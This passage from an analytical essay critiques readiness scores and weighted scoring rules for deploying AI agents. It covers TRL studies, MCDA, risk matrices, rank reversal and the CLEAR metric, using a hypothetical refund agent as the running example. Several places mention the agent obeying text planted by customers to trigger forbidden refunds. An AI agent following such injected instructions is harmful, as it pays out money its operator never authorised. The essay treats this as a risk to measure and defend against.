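| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

The trend is clear, and the largest drop comes at level 6, where the defence gate sits. A curve of the form

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

fits the figures with an R² of 0.94, meaning that it accounts for 94% of the variation. But this is variation among the five averages, not among the 28 programmes. Averaging hides the differences between programmes at the same level, and these were large. At every level, including 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. A second curve, fitted to the worst delay at each level, gives about 210% for level 4. Someone who knew only that a programme was starting at level 4 could expect it to be late but could hardly say by how much. Dubos and colleagues themselves advise caution about the R², since they had only about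 six programmes per level.

They also proposed using the result to plan rather than to pass or block a programme. They calculated that if a programme starts at level 6 and adds 30% to its schedule, it still has a 50% chance of overrunning the extended schedule. Adding 43% reduces that chance to 20%. The calculation assumes that delays follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), although they acknowledge having too little data to tell whether this is true.

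Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the same 28 programmes and disputed the earlier paper's link between TRL and schedule risk, its probability distributions and its modelling. GAO's account of the scale also casts doubt on that link, because a level describes maturity, whereas risk depends on how likely something is to go wrong and how serious the consequences would be.

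Conrow also co-authored a study of American weapon systems that did find a link with delay, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015). In that study, following GAO's guidance on technology maturity was related to changes in schedule but not in cost. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was related to both.

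Preliminary results from 32 weapon systems had looked far better. In *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012), published three years earlier, the curves linking technology maturity to delay and to cost growth before the design review had R² values of 0.988 and 0.991, respectively. This analysis had also grouped the systems by maturity before fitting a curve. The full study did not support the link with cost, which had the slightly better fit of the two. An organisation that sees a near-perfect fit between a readiness score and later outcomes should ask whether the fit applies to individual cases or to group averages.

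Katz's doctoral thesis of the same title reports a lack of evidence that the Defense Department's maturity guidance, as distinct from GAO's, affected cost or schedule.

Other studies have also had mixed results. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 defence programmes. Programmes at level 7 or above when system development began finished practically on time and on budget. Those below level 7 were 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%. But Olechowski and colleagues cite other research that found no significant correlation between carrying out a formal readiness assessment and programme performance. Starting with mature technology may help even if formally assessing it adds little.

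GAO supports its case by comparing four products. The Comanche helicopter began with critical technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-armour weapon with technologies at levels 2 and 3 had 88% cost growth and a 62% delay. A Hughes satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with two technologies at level 8 had no overruns or delays. But both troubled products were weapons and both successful ones were commercial, so the type of customer could explain the results as well as TRLs do. GAO also notes in a footnote that the Comanche was late and expensive for many reasons, including changes to its scope and funding. These four examples are not enough to support GAO's statement that TRLs "have proven to be reliable indicators" of eventual success.

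### What else could explain the link

Ambitious programmes tend to need new technology, but they also tend to run late for other reasons. Suppose a space agency orders one satellite that repeats an earlier design and another to measure something no satellite has measured before. The second starts at a lower readiness level because it needs new sensors. It probably also has less settled requirements, more parts that have never worked together and engineers who are new to the problem, so it might well run late even if the sensors were ready from the start.

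Dubos and colleagues mention complexity and the programme manager's experience as possible causes of delay, but their analysis used only the TRL and the planned and actual durations. Dubos and Saleh later also examined the number of instruments on a spacecraft and how widely the instruments' TRLs differ.

Management could produce the same pattern. A manager who accepts unproven technology to win funding may accept an unrealistic timetable for the same reason. Slippage also depends on the original estimate, so a programme will show little delay if its manager allowed for trouble in the plan. Dubos and colleagues suspect that generous schedules explain why some programmes with immature technology finished on time.

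If programmes at level 4 usually run late, a buyer can treat that level as a warning and plan for delay, whatever the cause. But a gate also requires developers to raise the level before they proceed, which reduces delay only if immature technology was causing it. Six more months of sensor tests may raise the second satellite to level 6 but leave its requirements as unsettled as before.

All these studies also measured delay or cost, mostly during development, which are the wrong outcomes for judging an AI agent. A retailer may release a refund agent on schedule and find that it pays wrong refunds from its first day. So even the consistent finding that immature technology tends to come with delay is not direct evidence of whether a system behaves safely in use.

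### Why levels do not combine into a system score

Assessors rate components one at a time, but failures often occur where components connect, so a system can consist entirely of mature parts that don't work together. An engineer at Alstom told Olechowski and colleagues that a technology is not ready "unless it integrates with what's around it". A BP manager with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the biggest mistakes on poor management of interfaces.

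In 2006 researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a remedy, the system readiness level. Assessors rate the "integration readiness" of each connection between two components from 1 to 9. A formula multiplies these ratings by the components' TRLs and averages the results into one system score between 0 and 1.

Arithmetic on TRLs, such as averaging them, has no sound basis, because TRLs are ordinal and nothing in their definitions makes the steps equal. The NASA data suggest that the steps are very uneven: average slippage was 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6 and 19% at level 7. Two components at levels 5 and 7 have the same average TRL as two at level 6, but the average slippage for levels 5 and 7 is 38%, compared with 20% for level 6.

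Multiplying the levels assumes even more than equal steps between them, because it treats level 8 as twice level 4. A component at level 8 with a connection at level 4 gives a product of 32, and so does a component at level 4 with a connection at level 8, although finishing a connection is different work from developing a component that has barely left the laboratory. Olechowski and colleagues also report Jimenez and Mavris's objection that the formula assumes the two ratings are independent. They can't be fully independent, since engineers can hardly prove a connection to a part that doesn't yet exist in its final form.

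John Deere tried the method on one of its projects and dropped it. "We started working on the math and it didn't work," an engineer there recalled. GAO says several programmes have used the method successfully, though it has a much shorter history than TRLs.

An average of levels can still be somewhat informative. The programme levels in the NASA study were averages, and they correlated with delay, but this could be learned only by comparing them with actual delays. An average also doesn't mean what a level means, because a programme that averages 6 may contain components that have never passed the test for level 6.

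Taking the lowest level instead of the average avoids the arithmetic, because it requires only that the levels be in order. Many engineers use this "weakest link" method. The lowest level identifies the least proven part but not how hard it is to fix, so the method can overstate a problem. A BP manager described a blowout preventer, the safety device that seals an oil well, that fell to level 3 because nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. A test in a pressure chamber could quickly have raised the valves to level 5.

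### Versions for AI

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to systems that learn from data. At each level, a team has to pass a review, meet set standards for code and testing, and update a "TRL Card" that summarises the state of the work. A system is rated at the level of its lowest-rated part. An earlier version, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), begins at level 0, where only the leader of the research team reviews the idea. The group of reviewers changes as the work advances. Projects can also move down the scale when a review finds a problem, and the top level includes monitoring after release. NASA's scale barely covers either. These features make the framework more useful for managing development, but they don't show whether its levels predict failures in use.

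Browne and Bailey, in their proposal for military AI, argue that a TRL can miss the failures that matter most. A model may reach level 7, which means a prototype has been demonstrated in its real environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, an image-recognition system trained mostly on daytime pictures may pass a daytime trial but fail at dusk. They propose adding five criteria and requiring a system to meet a minimum on each: alignment with the commander's intent, confidence justified by testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

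These criteria cover much that a TRL omits, but they are harder to judge. Reviewers can check whether a prototype has flown, whereas Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding whether an AI system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement, and that measures of human readiness can be subjective. If engineers disagree about what "demonstration" means, they are unlikely to agree more easily about alignment. Browne and Bailey argue for the criteria and describe how to apply them, but give no evidence that ratings on them are consistent or predict failures.

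Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, hand the rating to language models. They merged three existing frameworks into a nine-level scale for AI and built a panel of model judges to apply it. One judge reads a description of a project and assigns a level from the most realistic test it reports. Six others each look for a stated weakness in one area: the definition of the task, the availability, quality and legality of the data, expert knowledge, or the algorithm. Ordinary program code then takes the minimum,

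level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ),

where ℓ is the first judge's level and each c is a cap of 9, 6 or 4, depending on how serious the weakness is. The last term, ρ, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. A final judge can lower the result but not raise it.

The test covered ten graduate theses from one Mexican institution. Vasquez and colleagues compared the panel with a single judge that used three scales in turn: the original TRLs, a version the European Commission had adapted to AI, and their own scale.

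| Scale | Judge | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | Single | 4.7 |
| AI-adapted TRL | Single | 6.2 |
| Unified scale | Single | 4.7 |
| Unified scale | Panel | 4.5 |

With the AI-adapted wording, the single judge rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which means a working prototype in its real environment. The judge gave one of them this rating despite noting that its test, which used a real camera, was limited to reconstructing the shape of one object.

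The figures from Vasquez and colleagues suggest that the inflation they found with single judges came mostly from the wording of the scale, although they conclude that the panel avoids it. On the same unified scale, a single judge and the panel differed by only 0.2 levels on average and gave eight of the ten theses the same level. Separating the two explanations would require applying a similar panel to the AI-adapted wording. That the scores were inflated is also an inference, though a reasonable one, because no experts had rated the theses and the comparison relies on the fact that student projects are seldom close to deployment.

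The panel did catch a weakness that the single judge missed. A thesis on detecting tomatoes stated that its validation images were unevenly divided between categories, and the data-quality judge quoted the sentence and capped the level at 4. But all the judges were the same small open model, run once, so they may miss the same problems. The rules also don't penalize omissions. They cap a project's level if its description states that its data may be unlawful, but not if the description omits the subject, which gives a developer who writes the description a reason to leave it out.

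### Where AI agents break the scale

A TRL applies only if the system in use is the one that engineers tested. Under NASA's guidance, a component is at level 9 only if an identical unit has worked in the identical configuration and environment. In a different configuration, an identical unit can drop to level 5. *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, from the National Academies Press, gives the example of a new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle. The engine starts again at whatever level fits it, rather than inheriting level 9.

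Developers change agents far more often than NASA changes engines, and after each new model, prompt or tool the configuration is no longer identical. Assessors who applied the rule strictly would have to move the agent back down the scale after every such change, while applying it loosely would let an agent that nobody has tested keep a level 9. Even for conventional technology, the experts GAO consulted said that a rating stays useful for one to six months. GAO also describes assessing software-only systems as a practice that was still developing.

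The scale also relies on engineers knowing the environment well enough to reproduce its hardest conditions. They can list the vacuum, radiation, vibration and temperatures a spacecraft will meet. The refund agent's environment is mostly what customers write, and some customers will look for wording that makes it pay. The environment also grows when the retailer gives the agent new permissions. A test with last month's complaints is realistic, but it may leave out the messages that would cause the worst losses.

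A single demonstration also proves less for an agent than for most hardware, because an agent's results vary between runs. An agent that takes open-ended requests has no single readiness level. The European Commission's researchers, whose AI version of the scale Vasquez and colleagues tested, point out that a level means little until someone specifies how general the task is. The refund agent might be at level 9 for looking up orders and at level 4 for resolving any customer complaint.

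The retailer can still use the idea behind the scale, recording the most realistic test a system has passed. For an agent, that record would have to name the version, its tools and permissions, the kinds of request, the number of runs and the number of failures. An entry such as "Version 12, with a refund limit of $50, handled 2,000 real complaints under supervision and made three wrong payments" is more useful than "level 7" to whoever must decide on deployment.

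## Combining ratings into one number

Averaging technology readiness levels has no sound basis, but adding up ratings is sometimes justified. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, have worked out the conditions under which a weighted sum accurately represents people's preferences. It would be hard to show that the refund agent's total of 77 meets those conditions, and other reasonable ways of combining the same five ratings would have blocked the agent.

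### When a weighted sum is legitimate

A founding text of the field is Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), the manuscript of a book that came out the following year. Several rival schools have grown up since, which Belton and Stewart (2002) survey in *Multiple criteria decision analysis*, but the most common model is still the additive one:

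v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a).

This has the same form as Maiorano's readiness formula. v(a) is the overall value of option a, and each vᵢ converts the option's performance on one criterion into a value between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 100).

The values have to form an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal improvements. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the example of a doctor choosing where to work, who rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Besides ranking the cities, these numbers imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for the doctor than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Some economists distrust such judgements because no actual choice reveals them. Smith and Dyer reply that anyone who scores each criterion separately and then adds the scores is already relying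 on such judgements, usually without noticing.

The criteria also have to be preferentially independent. Roughly, how much of one criterion people would give up for another must not depend on the level of a third. With three or more criteria, an additive function can represent someone's preferences only if this holds for every subset of the criteria.

The refund agent probably breaks this condition. If a clerk approves every refund, the retailer might let security fall from 60 to 40 to raise task success from 80 to 90, because the clerk will catch most forged claims. If the agent pays refunds by itself, the retailer would refuse the same exchange, so no fixed set of weights can represent both preferences.

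Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives a case from medicine where adding makes no sense. Health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality, because zero extra years are worth nothing however healthy they would have been. Losses from a faulty agent work the same way, since they depend on how often a fault occurs multiplied by how much is lost each time.

Morton usually recommends replacing the interacting criteria with the more basic aim they serve. A house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but doesn't need both, can rate "places to exercise" instead. The retailer could replace security and human oversight with the money it expects to lose to forged claims, which testers can estimate with the clerk in place.

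Independence alone doesn't make it valid to add the ratings. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a function of yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so a correct additive score exists. But if an analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, while the midpoint on the correct additive score is about 0.45. A score built from answers like 0.6 can put the options in the wrong order.

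### Weights and ranges

A weight is a rate of exchange between two scales, so people should set weights by comparing "swings", which are stated improvements from the bottom of a scale to the top. For example, they can decide whether to pay a certain sum for a safety feature that would save a certain number of lives. Because weights depend on such comparisons, Morton calls it meaningless to ask simply how important one criterion is relative to another, such as whether money matters more than lives.

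British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, explains the difference with the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

To find swing weights, the retailer first has to describe both ends of each scale. For security, 0 might mean that planted text leads to a forbidden refund in one attempt out of five, and 100 that it never does in 500 attempts. For documentation, 0 might be a one-page summary and 100 a complete manual. The retailer then asks which criterion it would raise to 100 first if an agent scored 0 on all of them.

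Suppose it picks security and gives that swing 100 points. It judges the swing in task success to be 80% as valuable, so that gets 80 points. It then gives human oversight 50, monitoring 40 and documentation 10. Dividing each by the total of 280 gives weights of 0.29 for task success, 0.36 for security, 0.18 for oversight, 0.14 for monitoring and 0.04 for documentation. With the same ratings, the refund agent now scores 71 and fails.

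The weights also have to change when the ranges do. On a scale that runs from ten seconds (0) to one second (100), cutting response time from three seconds to one adds 22 points. On a scale that runs from three seconds to one, the same cut adds 100. Narrowing the scale without lowering the weight therefore makes each second count four and a half times as much. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, cite a textbook warning that changing the ranges without adjusting the weights can change which option ranks first. They also found that students who said they understood swing weights went back to judging importance as soon as they felt familiar with the criteria.

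The British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026*, advises against simple weighting and scoring because it "lacks an objective basis". The guide permits multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) with swing weights and an expert facilitator, but only to narrow a long list of options. For the final comparison, the supplementary guidance requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

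### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

On an ordinal scale such as Sure's 0-to-4 rubric, an average depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose agent X gets 3, 1 and 1 on three dimensions and agent Y gets 2, 2 and 2. Y has the higher total, by six points to five. But the retailer may think that going from documenting a rule (level 2) to having software enforce it (level 3) is worth much more than one point, and relabel the five levels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6, which keeps them in the same order. X then has the higher total, by seven points to six.

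The retailer can avoid this by asking its decision-makers what each level is worth. Morton describes asking people what share of a full improvement's benefit they would get from a partial one, then checking that answer against their other answers. If level 2 gives a quarter of the benefit of reaching level 4, it gets 25 points out of 100 rather than 50. This takes more work than averaging the raw ratings, and the resulting numbers are still opinions, but they estimate the benefit of each level, which is what the formula needs.

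Measured quantities may also need converting into value scores. In Morton's example of buying a house, a price rise from £180,000 to £220,000 lowers the house's score by 50 points, but a rise from £120,000 to £160,000 lowers it by only about 30. A retailer might likewise care far more about response time growing from eight seconds to ten than from one second to three.

### Overlapping criteria

Two criteria that measure the same thing give it twice the weight. Suppose the retailer's reviewers had given the refund agent 30 for security, making its total 74.5 and closing the gate. Someone then adds a sixth criterion, "audit trail", with a weight of 0.15. Reviewers judge it from the same logs as monitoring and again give 90. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the total is

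(74.5 + 0.15 × 90) / 1.15 = 76.5,

and the agent passes. The retailer has learned nothing new about it. The addition has also reduced the weight on security from 0.25 to 0.22.

Yes/no checklists have the same problem, though it is harder to see. If every item counts equally, a category with ten items has five times the weight of a category with two, whether or not anyone intended this. Long checklists may have many paperwork items simply because paperwork is easy to divide into items.

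Two ratings that rise and fall together don't necessarily overlap, though. For example, good teams may produce both secure agents and complete manuals. The British guidance therefore advises against dropping one of two correlated criteria unless performance on one directly affects performance on the other. A practical test is whether an agent could do well on one item and badly on the other, and whether the retailer would care about the difference.

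### Risk matrices

Reviewers often assess hazards with a risk matrix, a table that combines frequency and severity ratings into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They could also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

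All of this can happen with the refund agent. Suppose its reviewers call a fault frequent if it occurs at least 50 times a month, and severe if it costs at least $500 each time. They rate a fault "high" if it is both, "medium" if it is only one, and "low" if it is neither.

| Fault | Times a month | Cost each time | Monthly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund twice | 65 | $100 | $6,500 | Medium |
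| Obeys text planted by a customer | 10 | $650 | $6,500 | Medium |
| Refunds goods nobody returned | 40 | $350 | $14,000 | Low |
| Refunds a bulk order in full | 45 | $2,000 | $90,000 | Medium |

The third fault costs more than twice as much as either of the first two but gets a lower rating. The fourth gets the same rating as the first two, though it costs nearly fourteen times as much as either.

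The first three faults also illustrate Cox's result that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Its users would then do better to rank the hazards at random. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that hazards quite commonly follow this pattern. Agents' faults may well follow it too, since developers tend to notice and fix those that are frequent and severe.

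Cox nevertheless concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution rather than abandon them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This seems feasible for the refund agent, because its losses are in dollars and testers can count how often each fault occurs. Even a rough estimate of 30 to 50 cases a month at $300 to $400 each would show that the third fault is worse than the first two. Damage to a company's reputation is harder to quantify, and a matrix may still help people start discussing it.

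### How good marks offset a bad one

Adding ratings lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which is often what people want. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to compensate for a loss on another. In the retailer's formula, which weights security at 0.25 and documentation at 0.10, gaining 25 points for documentation makes up for losing 10 points for security. A manager asked to approve that exchange directly might well refuse.

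The formula also lets an agent score 0 on any one criterion except task success and still pass. An agent that scores 0 on a criterion with weight w and 100 on all the others gets a total of 100(1 − w). Security has a weight of 0.25, so an agent that scores 0 on it can still reach the pass mark of 75. A score of 0 on task success, which has a weight of 0.30, limits the total to 70.

*CLEAR*, a framework for company agents that Mehta (2025) proposed in *Beyond Accuracy*, has the same weakness. Its formula is

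CLEAR = w_C·C + w_L·L + w_E·E + w_A·A + w_R·R,

where C is cost, L is latency (response time), E is success at the task, A is security and compliance with policy, and R is the share of trials in which the agent succeeds eight times running. Each weight is 0.2 unless the user changes it. Mehta calls policy violations "hard failures" and warns that one unauthorised disclosure of data can cancel out otherwise perfect performance. Yet an agent that scored 0 on A and was perfect in every other respect would get 0.80.

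The weighted geometric mean makes a low rating harder to offset. It multiplies the ratings together, each raised to the power of its weight. For the refund agent,

90^0.30 × 40^0.25 × 85^0.20 × 90^0.15 × 95^0.10 ≈ 73.

A stricter rule uses the lowest rating as the overall score. The choice of rule decides whether the agent passes, even though the ratings, the pass mark and any weights are the same.

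| Rule | Refund agent | Agent with 77 on every criterion | Refund agent at a pass mark of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 77 | 77 | Pass |
| Weighted geometric mean | 73 | 77 | Block |
| Minimum | 40 | 77 | Block |

The geometric mean treats a fall from 80 to 40 as equivalent to a fall from 40 to 20, so it needs a scale with a true zero, which the documentation ratings lack. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. Otherwise the rule is less strict than it may look, because the refund agent would pass again if its security rating rose from 40 to 45. The retailer should choose a rule by deciding which trade-offs between ratings it would accept, before it knows how each rule would score the agent under review.

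### Minimum scores and hard blocks

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a Google rubric for machine-learning systems, is probably the best-known readiness score that uses a minimum to combine ratings. It lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the results, and a full point if software repeats the test automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A system with six points in three sections and one in the fourth has 19 of 28 points overall but a final score of 1, which the rubric associates with possible "serious holes in reliability".

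Breck and colleagues chose the minimum of the four section scores because they considered all four sections important and wanted teams to work on each of them. They acknowledge that an engineer can do a lot of useful work without raising the score. They went through the rubric with 36 Google teams, and some that worked only with images or sound felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. Under this rule, a section that fits a system badly can determine its entire score.

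Passing some tests can still make up for skipping others in the same section. Breck and colleagues describe one monitoring test as perhaps the most important of all and the least often used. It checks that the system computes its inputs the same way in use as in training. A team can skip that test, pass the other six and score 6 out of 7 for monitoring, which falls in the rubric's highest band.

A hard block takes a critical item out of the sum. *The Green Book 2026* uses the same idea in its preferred method for narrowing a long list. Any option that fails a critical success factor gets a red rating and is removed before the others are compared. Morton also suggests removing unacceptable options when decision-makers refuse to trade harm against other benefits. For the refund agent, the retailer could require a security score of at least 60 and use the total only for agents that meet that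 minimum.

An agent can have a high total score and still fail a minimum requirement. Mehta's paper calls for agents in critical roles to succeed eight times in a row in at least 80% of trials. The best of the six agents in the study managed 72.8%, so none of them would have qualified for a critical role. Yet the best agent's *CLEAR* score is 0.87 when calculated from the published measurements with equal weights.

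Hard blocks reduce false passes but increase false blocks. Suppose an organisation has ten hard blocks, and each has a 5% chance of stopping a sound agent by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is lower if the same agents tend to trigger several blocks, but it still grows with each block added.

A minimum is also very sensitive to rating errors. Suppose an agent deserves 80 on each of five criteria, and reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. The average rating will be close to 80, because high and low errors partly cancel. The lowest rating will average about 68, or about 64 with twelve criteria. Many sound agents would therefore fall below a pass mark of 75 because one reviewer was harsh or happened to rate too low.

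If raters split 60 to 40 on a question, as security professionals did over the Scope item in CVSS, making it a hard block leaves the decision largely to whoever reviews the agent. Hard blocks should therefore be reserved for requirements that reviewers can check consistently and that nobody would give up for better scores elsewhere, such as making no forbidden payments in a standard set of attacks. "Human oversight is adequate" would be a poor requirement to use. Every agent also has to face the same number of attacks, since one that faces 5,000 has more chances to fail than one that faces 50.

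### Scores that depend on the other candidates

An agent's score can also change depending on which other agents it is compared with. The classic example comes from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's method for building scores from pairwise comparisons. In *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, Belton and Gear (1983) showed that adding a copy of an existing option could reverse the order of the others, an effect known as rank reversal.

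The fault appears in a small example with two agents rated on two equally weighted criteria. The method divides each rating by the total for its criterion, so each criterion's shares add up to 1.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Average share | Average share after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Agent B | 20 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

B leads until a copy of B joins the comparison, and then A leads. The copy raises the total for criterion 1 from 100 to 120 and the total for criterion 2 from 60 to 110. Because each score is divided by its criterion's total, a point on criterion 2 loses almost half its value, while a point on criterion 1 loses only a sixth. The relative value of points on the two criteria therefore changes even though the weights stay the same. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes the problem to this link between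 the weights and the normalisation, and proposes adjusting them together.

Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, avoid the reversal by multiplying ratings instead of adding them. B's ratings multiply to 1,000 and A's to 800, and dividing a whole column by any number leaves B ahead. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal doesn't in itself invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify the situations that suit it. A deployment gate is unlikely to be one of them, because testing a second agent doesn't change how safe the first one is.

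*CLEAR* shows what this kind of dependence can do to a pass mark. It puts cost and latency on a scale from 0 to 1 by min-max scaling:

scaled value = (highest − own) / (highest − lowest),

so the cheapest agent in the comparison gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0. An agent called Plan-Execute cost $1.24 per task. The cheapest of the six agents cost $0.27, and the most expensive, Reflexion, cost $5.12. Plan-Execute's scaled cost is therefore (5.12 − 1.24) / (5.12 − 0.27) = 0.80, and the same calculation for latency gives 0.66. Its other three values are 0.719, 0.88 and 0.645, and the average of all five is 0.741.

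Removing Reflexion, which was also the slowest, lowers the highest cost to $2.87. Plan-Execute's scaled cost then drops to 0.63 and its scaled latency to 0.35. Its score is now 0.644, even though the agent itself has not changed.

| Agent | Score among all six | Score without Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| Plan-Execute | 0.741 | 0.644 |
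| ToolFormer | 0.700 | 0.598 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 0.629 | 0.439 |

Mehta offers the composite for comparing agents and sets no pass mark. The ranking is little affected here, because the five remaining agents stay in the same order. But with a pass mark of 0.70, Plan-Execute and ToolFormer would both pass in the first comparison and fail in the second.

Min-max scaling can distort scores more when fewer agents are compared. If an organisation compared only Domain-Tuned and ReAct-GPT-o3, which cost $0.27 and $0.31 per task, the four-cent difference would give Domain-Tuned a 1 for cost and ReAct-GPT-o3 a 0. Their latencies of 3.8 and 4.2 would also become 1 and 0, and ReAct-GPT-o3's combined score would fall from 0.80 to 0.41.

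Defenders of scoring have a good answer to this: fix the ends of each scale in advance. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* argues for fixed ranges because ranges taken from the current options tend to exaggerate small differences. Morton describes one way to set them, with 0 for performance that is neutral in absolute terms and 100 for performance that is good. Adjusting the weights whenever the ranges change isn't enough for a gate. If the weights on cost and latency shrank in proportion to their ranges, removing Reflexion would leave the other agents in the right order, but Plan-Execute's score would still fall to 0.68 because a different agent would set the zero point.

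Fixed ranges keep an agent's score from changing with the other agents' results, but somebody still has to choose the ranges. With equal weights, Plan-Execute scores 0.71 if cost runs from $0 to $5 and latency from 0 to 15 seconds, and 0.63 if the ranges are $0 to $3 and 0 to 10 seconds. Both choices look reasonable, but if the pass mark is 0.70, the agent passes only with the wider ranges. To choose between them, the retailer has to decide how much saving a dollar or a second is worth compared with, say, fewer policy violations. Swing weights express that judgment.

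### Testing whether the decision survives

Nobody knows the exact weights that represent an organisation's values, so a score should come with a test of how much the weights affect the result. Morton regards this sensitivity analysis as essential to the method, because the aim is to help people explore a decision and there is no single right answer when objectives conflict. In an example in the British guidance, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5, but changing the four weights from 25, 50, 10 and 15% to 20, 60, 10 and 10% puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The example also shows, apparently by accident, how much one rating can matter, because an earlier table in the guidance gives C 40 on the first criterion instead of 80, and with 40 it would lose under both sets of weights.

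The simplest test changes one weight and rescales the others in proportion. Let r be the agent's rating on that criterion, B the weighted average of its other ratings and P the pass mark. The total equals the pass mark when the weight is

w* = (B − P) / (B − r).

For the refund agent's security, r is 40 and B is 67 / 0.75 = 89.3, so w* is 14.3 / 49.3 = 0.29.

| Criterion | Current weight | Weight at which the agent fails |
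|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.30 | Below 0.19 |
| Security | 0.25 | Above 0.29 |
| Human oversight | 0.20 | None |
| Monitoring | 0.15 | Below 0.02 |
| Documentation | 0.10 | None |

The weights on oversight, monitoring and documentation are hardly worth debating, but the weight on security matters because raising it to 0.30, the current weight on task success, would block the agent.

Several weights may be wrong at once, so a second test finds the combination of errors that lowers the total most, within limits that everyone accepts. If each weight could be up to 0.05 too high or too low, the worst case moves 0.05 from documentation to security and 0.05 from task success to oversight. The total falls by 3 points to 74, and the agent fails. In the best case it rises to 80. The agent still passes in the worst case only if no weight is off by more than about 0.033, and few organisations could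 claim to know their values that precisely.

Sometimes people can agree only on the order of the weights. Suppose the retailer's managers agree that task success matters at least as much as security, security at least as much as oversight, and so on down the list. The highest and lowest possible totals are among those found by dividing the weight equally among the first one, two, three, four or five criteria, which are 90, 65, 71.7, 76.3 and 80. The total could therefore be anywhere from 65 to 90, so the managers can't tell from the agreed order alone whether the agent should pass.

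An agent with 77 on every criterion passes all of these tests, because its total is 77 whatever the weights. If the refund agent's security were 70 instead of 40, its total would be 84.5, and it would fail only if the weight on security exceeded 0.74. For agents like these, a weighted sum with approximate weights is good enough, at least as a summary of the ratings. Morton notes that small imprecisions often make no difference to a result, and recommends looking for conclusions that hold under all the weights people are willing to defend.

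Changing the ratings can also change the result. With the original weights, the refund agent fails if its security rating drops below 32. Testers should therefore vary ratings and weights together, using the differences they have seen between reviewers and between runs.

Showing the individual ratings beside the total also helps. When the Treasury announced its new guide in *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing*, it said that benefit-cost ratios must not become "a crude pass/fail test" and promised ministers a more rounded assessment than one headline number. The refund agent's five ratings fit on one line, and anyone who reads them will notice the 40. Its managers can then ask how often planted text triggers a refund, how much each refund costs, and whether a lower payment limit would make the loss acceptable, instead of debating whether security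 deserves a weight of 0.25 or 0.30.

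## What it takes to show that a score predicts failure

The retailer still has to test whether its score predicts failure, however carefully it chooses the weights and formula. Medical researchers have the most experience with this kind of test. They use clinical prediction rules, which combine a few facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, to estimate the chance of a disease or a later event. Many of these rules are short checklists with a pass mark, and researchers test them in stages.

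### From a first version to a tested rule

In the first step, derivation, researchers define the outcome, record possible predictors for a group of patients, and look for the combination that best separates those who had the outcome from those who didn't. Designers of readiness scores tend to skip this step. Maiorano's weights reflect users' priorities and Mehta's are equal by default, so neither set comes from data on failures.

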